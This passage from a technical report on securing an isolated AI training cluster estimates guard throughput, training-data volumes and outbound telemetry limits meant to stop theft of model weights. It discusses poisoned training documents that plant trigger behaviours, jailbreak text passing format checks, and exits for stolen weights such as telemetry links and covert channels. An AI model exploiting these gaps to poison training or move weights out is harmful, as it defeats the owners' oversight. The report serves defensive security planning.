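| BAE Systems Secure Transfer Gateway | Up to 25 Gbps per blade | Data it checks for syntax, or wraps unchecked |
| BAE Systems XTS Guard 7 | None on its product page | |

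None of these figures comes with a file size, so a laboratory would have to run its own test to learn how fast a guard would pass its data.

### Large files and small ones

File size could explain much of the difference between streams and files. Some of a guard's work grows with the number of bytes and some with the number of files, so a simple model of the total time is:

T = 8V ÷ B + N × t ÷ k

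V is the volume in gigabytes, and B is the speed in Gbps at which the guard checks a continuous stream. N is the number of files, t is the fixed time per file in seconds, and k is the number of files the guard handles at once. Inspected throughput is 8V ÷ T.

The example below uses 1 terabyte of data and sets B to 9 Gbps, based on Everfox's top figure. It assumes that connecting, identifying the format, starting a clean filter and logging add a fixed 20 milliseconds per file, which is a guess.

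| How the terabyte arrives | Number of files | Time for the bytes | Time for the fixed costs | Inspected throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabyte files | 100 | 889 s | 2 s | 8.98 Gbps |
| 100-kilobyte files, one at a time | 10 million | 889 s | 200,000 s | 0.04 Gbps |
| 100-kilobyte files, 16 at a time | 10 million | 889 s | 12,500 s | 0.60 Gbps |

The same guard takes 15 minutes to process the large files and 56 hours to process the small ones. Processing 16 small files at a time cuts the 56 hours to under four, which is still 15 times as long as the large files take. With these values, the fixed time per file exceeds the time spent on its bytes whenever the file is smaller than about 22 megabytes.

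The Data Guard's ratings offer a rough check on the guess of 20 milliseconds per file. With that delay and the guard's stream speed of 8.5 Gbps, handling one file at a time, the model matches the guard's file rating for files of about 140 kilobytes if Forcepoint meant gigabits, or 1.2 megabytes if it meant gigabytes. Both are ordinary sizes for office documents, so the guess looks reasonable. They don't prove that the fixed delay is 20 milliseconds, because a slow document scanner would produce the same rating.

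Human review slows a transfer far more than the software does. If the rules send one small file in a thousand to a reviewer who needs two minutes for each, the terabyte produces 10,000 files to review. That would take one person 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

A laboratory can avoid most of the fixed per-file delays by packing its text into large files before they reach the guard. Each large file has to be one simple structure, such as a long list of records with the same schema, because the guard should unpack an ordinary archive and treat each file inside it separately. A petabyte divided into 2-gigabyte files, the largest that BAE's hardware will check, makes 500,000 files. At 20 milliseconds each, the fixed delays add less than three hours to a transfer that takes days.

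### Raise the Bar and the approved list

According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the Raise the Bar requirements are intended to cover cross-domain solutions for export as well as the US government's own equipment. The office keeps the detailed requirements on a government network. It revises them every year, according to Adam's (2024) slides for the US Defense Department, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*. Makers' descriptions give some idea of what compliant products look like. The High Speed Guard has two separate filtering engines, the XTS Guard 7 has duplicate filters for viruses and for XML, and the XD Bridge ST has a data diode at its core. Owl Cyber Defense warned customers in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that the stricter rules would affect cost and performance, but did not say by how much.

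A maker must put its guard through a laboratory assessment to get it onto the office's list of approved products, known as the baseline. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes the steps. In the first phase, typically the longest, the maker agrees on the guard's purpose and requirements with a government sponsor and submits design documents. An approved laboratory then installs the guard, checks its functions and security controls, and tries to break into it. This takes six to nine months and ends in a rating of the technical risk.

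For accreditation at the buyer's site, assessors retest the guard while it is connected to the systems it will serve, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk. That approval usually covers only one kind of use. Adam lists routine patching and annual re-accreditation after that. Neither Adam nor Owl mentions a minimum throughput that a guard must reach.

Testing schedules for these guards can slip. In a brochure dated May 2025, Owl Cyber Defense still said the XD Bridge ST would finish testing by 2024. The company has since announced in *XD Bridge ST* that the product passed. According to Owl's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, a guard for voice and video had passed its tests but had not yet been added to the list. BAE expected the US assessment of its XTS IRIS platform to finish in 2025. The British evaluation it announced in 2024 covered the platform and the voice and video application,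 but the ASDNews release does not mention the Secure Transfer Gateway, the application rated at 25 Gbps.

A faster version of a guard may need another laboratory assessment, because engineers gain speed by changing the parts that the assessors examined. They might rewrite the code that reads a format, run more filters at once or move a check from software into a chip, and any of these changes could open a way around a filter. Adam distinguishes a full assessment, which covers every feature, from a "delta" assessment, which covers all changes since the last test. If the laboratory finds faults, the repairs must be tested too. A new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard to Advance Secure Data Sharing* reports that the latest High Speed Guard went through another test cycle before its release in 2026, but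 doesn't mention any increase in speed.

The Department of Defense requires its own organisations to choose from the baseline list. A private laboratory with no link to a classified network can install an unlisted guard or write its own filters, and change them whenever it likes. But it then lacks independent evidence that the guard can withstand a capable state, the attacker SL5 is concerned with. The laboratory may be unable to buy a listed guard anyway. BAE Systems does not sell its cross-domain products to commercial organisations whose use of them could cause concern, and Owl Cyber Defense restricts its video guards to military and intelligence users in the United States and its Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

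### How much training data people could read

A guard needs rules that define what is safe to pass. People can write these rules for a military message with a fixed set of fields, but nobody knows how to write them for a web page that will become training data. In the *Security Architecture Overview* of the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of adversarial content an "open research problem". Much of the checking therefore falls to the human reviewers in staging.

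Human reviewers can read almost none of a large corpus. If an English word takes up six bytes, including the space, and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person reads 180 megabytes a year. A petabyte of text would then take about 5.6 million person-years. A thousand reviewers would read 0.018 per cent of it in a year, and a hundred reviewers would read 1.5 gigabytes, or 0.00015 per cent, in a month.

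The draft's detailed control limits review to what the software flags or cannot decide, but this still requires an implausibly precise filter. If the software wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, reviewers would receive about a terabyte of data, which would take 5,600 person-years to read. At this scale, a laboratory would have to let them check only a sample of the quarantined data and discard the rest unread, though the loss would hardly matter in so large a corpus. Reviewers would then mainly look for where the filter goes wrong.

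Sampling is much less useful for finding a deliberate attack in data that the filter has passed. Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 documents in a petabyte of text, which holds 200 billion documents of 5 kilobytes each. Reviewers reading a million documents at random would need about 28 person-years and would have a 1 in 200 chance of seeing any of the attacker's. They might not recognise one if they saw it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as data becomes wordier or more frequent.

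A company that trains frontier models has enough computing to screen a petabyte in staging in 29 days, at about 3 Gbps. If a server can search text for known patterns at 50 megabytes a second, eight servers would be enough. A small language model that judges the meaning of each document might process 1 megabyte a second on one AI processor, so this screening would need 400 processors. Both speeds are assumptions, but such a company has far more than 400 processors.

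### Token arrays as a restricted format

Software in the staging area could convert every document into tokens and send only an array of numbers, each standing for one token in the model's vocabulary, so that the guard would not need to interpret text. The guard would check that the header is correct, that the length matches it and that every number falls within the vocabulary. The last check takes one comparison per number. At 10 Gbps, with 32 bits per number, the guard would make about 312 million comparisons a second, which a programmable chip can easily do.

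Products with this division of labour already exist. In Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* (2024), software converts complex data into a simple form and hardware logic checks it at full line speed. BAE's transfer gateway works similarly. The conversion software may contain exploitable flaws, but its output goes through a check that is small enough to test thoroughly.

The check works against files that attack the software that opens them, such as a malformed image, a document with a hidden program or an archive that expands until it fills the disk. None of these can cross in its original form. An attacker could still encode a program as valid tokens, but it would do nothing unless something inside the cluster decoded and ran it. If the attacker already had software inside, the tokens could carry instructions to it.

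Poisoned training data passes the check because it is made of ordinary words. An attacker could write thousands of fluent documents that teach the model to behave differently when it sees a certain phrase, or that repeat a false claim until the model learns it. Text that gets a model to ignore its restraints also passes, as does example code with a security flaw that the model may learn to reproduce. In BAE Systems' terms, the guard has verified the syntax of the data but not its meaning. In 2023, BAE listed hardware checks on meaning as a future feature, but it meant checking whether a value makes sense in a business process, not what a paragraph will do to a model. With some encodings, even the syntax check rejects almost nothing. If the vocabulary has exactly 65,536 tokens and each token is stored as a 16-bit number, every possible number is valid.

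The simple format also has practical drawbacks. Each array works only with the vocabulary that produced it, so a laboratory that changed its vocabulary would have to convert the corpus and send it all again, unless it could turn the old tokens back into text inside the cluster. Plain text with a check for valid characters avoids this problem and gives most of the same protection. For video, the equivalent format would be raw pixels, which at the rates used above would increase one high-definition stream from 10 Mbps to about 1,490 Mbps. A guard that could check pixels at 100 Gbps would therefore deliver less than 1 Gbps of video, measured in its compressed form.

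A laboratory can therefore expect a guard to check the format of text at roughly the speeds that makers advertise for streams, while the search for harmful content takes place beforehand in staging. No product has a throughput for text that it has fully checked for poisoning, because no reliable check for poisoning exists.

Software has to run when it arrives, so it cannot cross as an array of tokens and needs the slower kind of inspection. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attack on both the software and the training data could do more damage than an attack on either alone. Software volumes are small enough to allow the slower inspection. Even at the lower reading of the Data Guard's file speed, 0.06 Gbps, a 100-gigabyte release would cross in about four hours.

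## How much data training brings in, and how fast it must arrive

Microsoft AI trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model mainly on 30 trillion tokens of text and code, according to *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). At four bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes, which a 10 Gbps link could carry in 27 hours. Frontier training therefore probably doesn't need petabytes of incoming text. Petabytes are more plausible for images, video and unfiltered web pages, but companies rarely publish the size of those collections in bytes.

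### Volume and time allowed

As a formula, the required rate is:

Q = 8V ÷ D

Q is in Gbps, V is the volume in gigabytes, and D is the time allowed in seconds. The table shows how long four volumes take to cross at four speeds. One terabit per second (Tbps) is 1,000 Gbps.

| Volume | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 terabytes | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
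| 1 petabyte | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 petabytes | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 100 petabytes | 25 years | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |

These times assume that file data fills the whole link. With standard headers and 10 per cent repair data, a 10 Gbps diode delivers about 8.65 Gbps of file data, so each transfer takes about 16 per cent longer.

It is tempting to treat the first day of training as the deadline, but a model reads its training data gradually over weeks or months. If data arrives at least as fast as the training run uses it, training can start almost at once. If the link is slower than that, the laboratory has to start the transfer early. With a steady rate of use, the head start is:

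W = 8V ÷ U − D

Here U is the usable throughput of the link and D is the length of the run. At a usable throughput of 8.65 Gbps, 10 petabytes take 107 days to transfer, so for a 90-day run the transfer has to begin 17 days before training does. For the same run, 100 petabytes would need a head start of 980 days, which is impractical. For 120 terabytes the formula gives a negative number, so no head start is needed.

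Laboratories usually mix their sources so that the model does not train on all the law books first and all the code last. A laboratory that sends data during the run can mix it in the staging area, so that each day's delivery is a representative sample of the whole.

Some data can arrive after training has started. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a training set of about 805 billion tokens, fixed as one sealed release and used in three phases. The first phase used 69 per cent of the tokens and consisted of broad web text, books, articles and code. The second used 26 per cent and gave more weight to mathematics, science and software. The last 5 per cent was selected material such as formal proofs and reference documents. In a 90-day run with these proportions, the material for the last phase could arrive as late as day 85.

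A sealed release also means that pretraining does not need a live internet feed. Microsoft's catalogue page for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, describes it as "a static model trained on an offline dataset".

### Text

Llama 4 Scout has the largest disclosed token count from 2025 or 2026 among the models compared here. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Meta's figures of about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for its sister model Maverick, both including images. Meta gave the overall data mixture for Llama 4 as more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. If the mixture was much smaller than 40 trillion tokens, Scout was trained on some of the data more than once, and repeated data only has to cross the boundary once.

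DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so it probably repeated little of the data. Microsoft AI used a similar total, with 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and another 3.55 trillion in a later phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code. Other developers used about half as much. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion.

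| Model | Tokens | Volume at 4 bytes per token | Time at 10 Gbps | Required rate over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | About 40 trillion, including images | 160 TB | 36 hours | 0.16 Gbps |
| MAI-Thinking-1, both phases | 33.55 trillion | 134 TB | 30 hours | 0.14 Gbps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 132 TB | 29 hours | 0.14 Gbps |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 22 trillion, including images | 88 TB | 20 hours | 0.09 Gbps |
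| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 68 TB | 15 hours | 0.07 Gbps |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 62 TB | 14 hours | 0.06 Gbps |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 50 TB | 11 hours | 0.05 Gbps |

The 90 days are an assumption, and a real run may be much shorter. Arcee AI pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days. A link needs 0.19 Gbps to deliver 68 terabytes in that time. DeepSeek's 132 terabytes would need 0.37 Gbps in the same time, which is still a small fraction of the capacity of one 10 Gbps diode.

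Four bytes per token is a slightly generous allowance. Three would be enough and would reduce 30 trillion tokens to 90 terabytes, but four is a standard size for numbers in a computer. Two would be too few, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, while DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 and the one Microsoft AI chose has 200,019. Extra information about each token can add to the volume. The Metis-1.6 data includes a second file for each part of the training set, which maps every token to a 16-bit code that ignores differences such as capital letters. This adds two bytes per token, a 50% increase if the tokens themselves take four.

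A laboratory might prefer to send plain text, which remains usable if the vocabulary changes. The appendix to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of web, scientific and news text that contains roughly 600 billion tokens in about 3.5 terabytes, or 5.8 bytes per token. At that ratio, 30 trillion tokens take up 175 terabytes, which need 0.18 Gbps over 90 days. That is about 46 per cent more than four-byte tokens need, before any compression, and the link has ample room for it.

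The ratio varies with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can treat several words as one token, and its developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Two companies' token counts for the same text can therefore differ by a fifth, but this matters little here because a fifth of 0.12 Gbps is 0.024 Gbps.

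The strongest models may have trained on far more text than the models in the table. A training set of 400 trillion tokens, ten times Scout's count, would take up 1.6 petabytes at four bytes per token. Importing it over 90 days would require 1.6 Gbps. A 10 Gbps diode with 8.65 Gbps of usable throughput could deliver it in about 17 days.

Part of a training set may not have to enter the cluster from outside, if a model running inside the cluster generates it. Meta used models to generate some of its data, according to Stanford CRFM. Microsoft AI chose not to use any model-generated text in pretraining, so all of its 30 trillion tokens would have had to come in from outside.

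Text could still exceed the capacity of one diode if a laboratory had to replace the whole corpus quickly, perhaps because someone discovered poisoned documents halfway through a run. Resending 120 terabytes in a day requires 11 Gbps. A laboratory can avoid most of this resending by dividing the corpus into parts that it can check and replace separately. The Metis-1.6 release consists of 806 such parts, each with its own hash, a kind of checksum. Each part holds about a billion tokens, or 4 gigabytes, and takes about three seconds to send at 10 Gbps.

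### Web pages, images and video

A downloaded web page contains menus, formatting code and scripts as well as text, and a laboratory discards many pages entirely. DeepSeek filtered out pages that were automatically generated or built from templates. Microsoft AI did all the processing of its sources in-house and tried to remove text written by AI. If a laboratory extracts and filters the text in the staging area, where it has to screen the data anyway, only the text it keeps needs to cross into the isolated cluster.

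A laboratory might bring in more than that for two reasons. Its filtering recipe is a valuable secret, and filtering in the staging area would put that recipe outside the most protected network. Its researchers also want to compare ways of filtering and mixing the data by training small models inside the cluster. Bringing in three times the final 120 terabytes over 90 days would require 0.37 Gbps. Bringing in everything the laboratory had downloaded might mean moving 10 petabytes, 57 times the 175 terabytes of plain text it would keep. That would require 10 Gbps over 90 days or 31 Gbps over 30 days.

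Token counts are a poor guide to the size of images. A model turns each picture into a certain number of tokens, and the picture's file can be far larger than those tokens. Suppose that a tenth of Scout's 40 trillion tokens came from images, that each image became 1,000 tokens and that each file was 500 kilobytes. Meta has not given any of these three numbers in its description of the data mixture, so this is only an illustration:

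- The 4 trillion image tokens stand for 4 billion pictures, which take up 2 petabytes.
- The remaining 36 trillion tokens take up 144 terabytes at four bytes each.

A tenth of the tokens would then account for more than 90 per cent of the incoming bytes. The pictures would need 2 Gbps over 90 days. If the laboratory first shrank each file to 100 kilobytes, the pictures would take up 400 terabytes and need 0.4 Gbps. The laboratory could send image tokens instead of pictures only if it had already finalized the program that produces them, and many developers train that program along with the rest of the model.

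The deadline for images depends on the training plan. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the conventional approach is to add most of the visual tokens in the later stages of training. This gives a laboratory extra weeks to bring in the images. Kimi K2.5 was trained on text and images jointly, which requires the images to start arriving earlier.

Video is the most likely reason for a laboratory to need tens of petabytes. At an assumed 10 megabits per second, an hour of high-definition video takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so 10 petabytes hold 2.2 million hours and 100 petabytes hold 22 million. Staging could greatly reduce the volume by lowering the resolution or keeping only some frames, if the model can learn from the smaller version. At 1 megabit per second, the 22 million hours would take up 10 petabytes instead of 100.

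*Network Stats for Q4 2025*, from the American cloud storage company Backblaze, has the closest thing to a published figure for such collections. It describes AI customers' datasets as "multi-petabyte" and says they include images and video, but it doesn't give the size of any one dataset or name the customer who used it. A few petabytes is therefore credible for some training runs, but 100 petabytes remains a guess.

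### Software and training environments

Software is small compared with a training set, but people may be waiting for it. A cluster needs security fixes, new versions of the training program, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

After pretraining, a model also learns by trial and reward in environments. For a coding task, an environment may be a container with a software project, a bug for the model to fix, and tests that check the result. Microsoft AI ran this kind of training for thousands of steps and trained separate specialist models for scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety. The model generates its attempts inside the cluster, so only the tasks and environments have to come in.

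The sizes and deadlines in the next table are assumptions, except for the last volume, which comes from Microsoft AI's token count. For the environments, we assume the laboratory has 50,000 containers of 1 gigabyte each and replaces 5 per cent of them a day.

| Delivery | Volume | Time allowed | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent fix | 1 GB | 1 minute | 0.13 Gbps |
| Full software release | 100 GB | 1 hour | 0.22 Gbps |
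| New environments | 2.5 TB | 1 day | 0.23 Gbps |
| Replacement of the whole text corpus | 120 TB | 1 day | 11 Gbps |

The first delivery of all 50,000 containers would total 50 terabytes and take 11 hours at 10 Gbps. The real volume would probably be smaller, because containers often share large components that a laboratory would send only once.

Sending 10 petabytes of training data through a diode at 10 Gbps takes about three months, which could hold up an urgent software fix. The sending software can pause between files to let the fix through, and with files of 2 gigabytes, the fix waits at most 1.6 seconds. A separate small diode for software would also avoid the delay. In either case, sending the fix takes little time compared with the testing and signing by people that the SL5 draft requires before code may run in a weight enclave.

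Some training environments need two-way traffic, which an inward diode cannot carry at any speed. Kimi K2 learned from interactions with both real and synthetic environments. A synthetic environment can run entirely inside the cluster, but a real one, such as a live website, may require the model to send requests out and receive answers, perhaps many times for one task. The laboratory would then have to copy the website into the cluster, build an imitation of it, or do without that kind of training.

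### Why internal speeds are so much higher

In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta gave the speed between storage and processors in terabytes per second. That speed applies inside the cluster, not to data crossing its boundary. One terabyte per second is 8,000 Gbps, so using it as the boundary requirement would make a 10 Gbps diode seem 800 times too slow.

Storage has to be so fast largely because it must save checkpoints as well as supply training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model in its current state, which the cluster saves regularly during a run so that it can resume after a failure. DeepSeek's newer model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At an assumed 10 bytes per parameter, which includes the working values that training needs, a checkpoint is 16 terabytes. To save it within a minute, the cluster has to write at about 2,100 Gbps.

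Training the same model requires text at a much lower rate. DeepSeek used at most 94.4 million tokens per training step, or 378 megabytes at four bytes per token. If a step takes 10 seconds, the whole cluster reads text at 0.3 Gbps. The 10 seconds is an assumption, but a plausible one, because training on 33 trillion tokens would then take about 40 days. Checkpoints in this example need about 7,000 times the throughput of the text, but they don't need to cross the boundary, and keeping them inside protects the weights they contain.

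Reading the same training data repeatedly also adds to internal traffic. Microsoft AI tests changes to its models on a series of smaller models with 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). Most tests of model design use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. A test that covers the six smallest sizes at 200 tokens per parameter reads about 3 trillion tokens, or 12 terabytes. A hundred such tests read 1.2 petabytes from a corpus that might take up only 120 terabytes. If the corpus is stored inside the cluster, the laboratory needs to bring it in only once for all of these tests.

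Traffic between the processors usually has its own network. According to the network equipment maker Cisco, companies that rent out AI clusters typically build an ordinary front-end network for users and managers and a separate, fast back-end network to connect the processors. A diode or guard at the cluster's edge would connect to the front-end network, so the speed of the back-end network doesn't affect how fast the device must be.

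The capacity of a data centre's outside connection does not show how much data it needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record fingerprints of everything entering and leaving an AI data centre, to let inspectors check compliance with an international agreement. A footnote describes a 100 Gbps link as typical at a data centre's edge. That figure is for a single link, and a large site may have several. It also comes from a paper about data centres that answer customers' questions, where traffic depends on the number of customers. Elsewhere, Cankaya and colleagues say that 100 Gbps would be more than most long-distance internet connections need.

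A laboratory that replaced a 100 Gbps link with a 10 Gbps diode would lose nine-tenths of its incoming capacity. The effect would depend on how much of the link it had been using. Text for a 90-day training run, arriving at 0.12 Gbps, would use about a thousandth of the original link.

### Storage outside the cluster

Some training clusters read their data from storage elsewhere, so the connection across the cluster's boundary must be as fast as the storage needs to be. Backblaze's customers store training data with the company and send it over its network to neoclouds, which rent out AI processors. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Backblaze said it routinely supports customer transfers of 100 Gbps to 1 Tbps.

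This is Backblaze's own description of a product it sells, B2 Overdrive, and it omits how long the transfers lasted and what share of them fed training runs. It is good evidence that outside storage can require very fast links, but weaker evidence that training uses data at anything like those speeds, because a customer might choose a fast transfer to avoid paying for idle rented processors. A petabyte takes 22 hours to arrive at 100 Gbps and more than nine days at 10 Gbps.

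Backblaze's later reports fit the idea of short, fast transfers, though not perfectly. *Network Stats for Q1 2026* (2026) describes neocloud traffic as very bursty and says that the company adds capacity in steps of 100 Gbps, and often 400 Gbps, to handle the peaks. Over the winter, traffic to neoclouds and large cloud providers fell from 36.4 per cent of Backblaze's total traffic to 25.5 per cent. One of Backblaze's hypotheses is that a large stored dataset may need no update for months while developers refine their code and models. But *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (2026) reports that neocloud traffic rose rapidly from January to March and stayed high until June. The number of neoclouds exchanging data with Backblaze also grew, so steady traffic across all of them does not show that any one training run needs a constant supply of data.

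An isolated cluster could not copy this arrangement with a diode. A training program normally requests each portion of data from storage, and a diode that points inwards blocks the request. The storage system would have to send everything in a fixed order without being asked, which would fail whenever the program needed earlier data again. DeepSeek encountered instability during training and sometimes returned the model to an earlier state, after which a program may need data that it has already read. The cluster would need its own storage to keep that data.

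It makes more sense to store the full dataset inside the enclave. Sending ten petabytes across once at 10 Gbps takes 93 days, but after that, every experiment and restart can read the data at internal network speed. The SL5 draft similarly advises placing systems that use large amounts of data inside the weight enclave. Storage elsewhere in the protected network would be more secure than Backblaze's, but its traffic would still have to enter the enclave.

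### Four scenarios

The four scenarios below cover the range from a text-only training run to a cluster with no bulk storage of its own.

| Scenario | Required rate | What rests on disclosed figures | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 terabytes of text over 90 days | 0.12 Gbps | 30 trillion tokens, from Microsoft AI | 4 bytes per token; 90 days |
| 10 petabytes in 30 days | 31 Gbps | Only that some AI datasets are "multi-petabyte", from Backblaze | The exact volume; 30 days |
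| 100 petabytes in 30 days | 309 Gbps | Nothing | The volume; 30 days |
| Storage left outside | 100 Gbps to 1 Tbps | Transfer speeds that Backblaze says it supports | That an isolated cluster would work this way and need the same speeds |

The text scenario is the best supported, and large errors would not change its conclusion. One 10 Gbps diode, with 8.65 Gbps of usable throughput, would fall behind a 90-day run only if the volume were more than 70 times as large. Under the assumptions above, software and new environments add a few tenths of a Gbps.

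The required rates in the two scenarios for images, video and raw web pages depend as much on the 30-day deadline as on the volume. Over 90 days, they fall to 10 Gbps for 10 petabytes and 103 Gbps for 100 petabytes. Over a year, they are 2.5 and 25 Gbps. A laboratory that collects video continuously can also send it continuously, so it has little reason to send the whole collection in one month. The 30-day deadline is realistic if the laboratory has just bought a large collection, or has just built the cluster and wants to use it at once. It could also carry in the first delivery to an empty cluster on disks, as the SL5 draft would allow.

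## Telemetry going out, and the limits set on it

A cluster of 100,000 AI processors might produce about 2.6 Gbps of routine monitoring data, which a single 10 Gbps diode could carry. But under an example limit that RAND suggested in 2024, a cluster holding a terabyte of weights could send out only about 12.7 kilobits per second (kbps), about 1/200,000 of the monitoring traffic. Outbound bandwidth is scarce mainly because owners restrict it to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

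### What a cluster reports about itself

*Telemetry* is data that machines automatically record and send about their own condition and work.

| Kind | Examples | What engineers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware health | Temperatures, voltages, memory errors, coolant pressure | Finding parts that have failed or soon will |
| Network counters | Error rates, repeated packets, queue lengths | Finding bad cables and congested switches |
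| Training metrics | The model's error on recent data, the size of each update, tokens per second | Checking that the model is still learning |
| Logs | Program starts, crashes, logins, changes of settings | Reconstructing a fault or a break-in |
| Detailed traces | Start time and duration of every operation on every processor | Finding out why training is slow |

The volume of telemetry depends on how many readings engineers take and how often. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) uses three readings from each graphics processor (GPU) in the Polaris supercomputer: how busy its cores are, how busy its memory is, and how much memory programs have reserved. The monitoring system takes these readings every five seconds and sends them to a database outside the machine. At this rate and 16 bytes per reading, 100,000 accelerators (GPUs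 and similar AI processors) would produce less than 8 Mbps.

Summit, another supercomputer, collects 460,000 power and temperature readings every second. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) puts the compressed stream at 1 megabyte a second, or about 2.2 bytes per reading. It also gives a figure of 8.5 terabytes a year, although 1 megabyte a second would add up to about 31 terabytes. Either way, the stream would fit through a 10 Mbps link.

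Detailed traces are much larger. *EROICA* (2025) reports that a full profile of a training job typically produces 100 megabytes a second for each worker, partly because it includes hardware readings taken 10,000 times a second. For 10,000 GPUs this comes to about 1 terabyte a second, or 8,000 Gbps, which the paper calls untenable.

Engineers therefore condense traces even when the data crosses no security boundary. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. A program on each server reduces the record of operations in each time window to a summary measured in kilobytes. The summaries feed dashboards and alarms, and the full traces go into bulk storage.

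### An estimate for 100,000 accelerators

The raw telemetry rate, in bits per second, is:

P = 8 × A × n × b

A cluster produces telemetry at a rate of A × n × b, where A is the number of accelerators, n is the number of readings each one produces per second, and b is the number of bytes per reading. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators that each produce 200 readings a second, and each reading takes 16 bytes (eight for the time, four to identify the sensor and four for the value). These assumed figures give 320 megabytes a second, or about 2.6 Gbps. Taking ten times as many readings would raise the rate to about 26 Gbps.

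An independent estimate for data centres in orbit gives a similar result. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes 10,000 telemetry channels for every 100 kilowatts of equipment, each read one to ten times a second at 4 to 8 bytes per reading. That comes to 35 to 690 gigabytes a day for each megawatt. At a rough guess, 100,000 accelerators and their supporting equipment draw 150 megawatts, so they would produce between 0.5 and 9.6 Gbps of telemetry.

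Compression to Summit's 2.2 bytes per reading would shrink the 2.6 Gbps to about 0.35 Gbps. Even uncompressed, the telemetry would need only 0.3 times the usable throughput of a 10 Gbps diode. The finer readings would need about 3 times that throughput, so they would require compression or a faster diode. Only full traces far exceed what any device on sale can carry, and no one has reason to send those out continuously.

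### How little the cap lets out

RAND (2024) introduces an output cap at Security Level 4 (SL4) and keeps it at SL5. It limits the combined output of all continuous connections from where the weights are stored to the outside world. Hardware must enforce the cap, for example with cables of limited bandwidth. RAND gives the example of a yearly total of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the threshold more accurately.

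The average rate that such a cap allows, in bits per second, is:

C = 8 × f × S ÷ 31,536,000

Here f is the permitted share per year, S is the size of the weights in bytes, and 31,536,000 is the number of seconds in a year. For 1 terabyte of weights and a share of 5 per cent, the allowance is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kbps. A 10 Gbps diode is nearly 800,000 times faster than that. It could send out the whole terabyte in 13 minutes, while a thief limited to the allowance would need 20 years. Even the 100 Mbps diodes that BAE and OPSWAT sell are nearly 8,000 times too fast.

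A thief might not need the full terabyte, however. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that part of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises owners to calculate the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

| Weights and rule | Allowance per year | Average rate |
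|---|---|---|
| 10 TB, 5 per cent | 500 GB | 127 kbps |
| 1 TB, 5 per cent | 50 GB | 12.7 kbps |
| 1 TB, 1 per cent | 10 GB | 2.5 kbps |
| 1 TB treated as 100 GB, 5 per cent | 5 GB | 1.3 kbps |

A cap calculated for a 1-terabyte model would protect a smaller model in the same enclave rather poorly, so the size of the smallest model worth stealing also matters. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would take more than three years to leak at 5 kbps. At 12.7 kbps, it would take about 17 months.

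The 1 per cent in the table comes from RAND's Security Level 3, which lists a limit below that share as one of several ways to let researchers run their own code on the weights. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each researcher and a limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. An attacker who had compromised many accounts could exploit this. The level-4 cap prevents this by counting every connection towards one total.

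The SL5 draft's own outbound cap comes with no such percentage. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds among the standard's open questions.

### Why an outward diode does not keep the weights in

A diode that points out of the cluster prevents an outside attacker from using that link to send in a command or a malicious file. But it passes any data that reaches its sending side. If malicious software got in another way, perhaps hidden in an update or installed by an employee, it could copy the weights to the telemetry server and send them out. The diode would also make the theft slightly harder to stop, because nobody could send a stop command over that link.

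IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report based partly on interviews with security experts, lists a data centre's main networks, its management networks and covert channels as ways for weights to leave. Telemetry often travels over management networks, so an outward diode for telemetry is one of the exits a laboratory has to protect.

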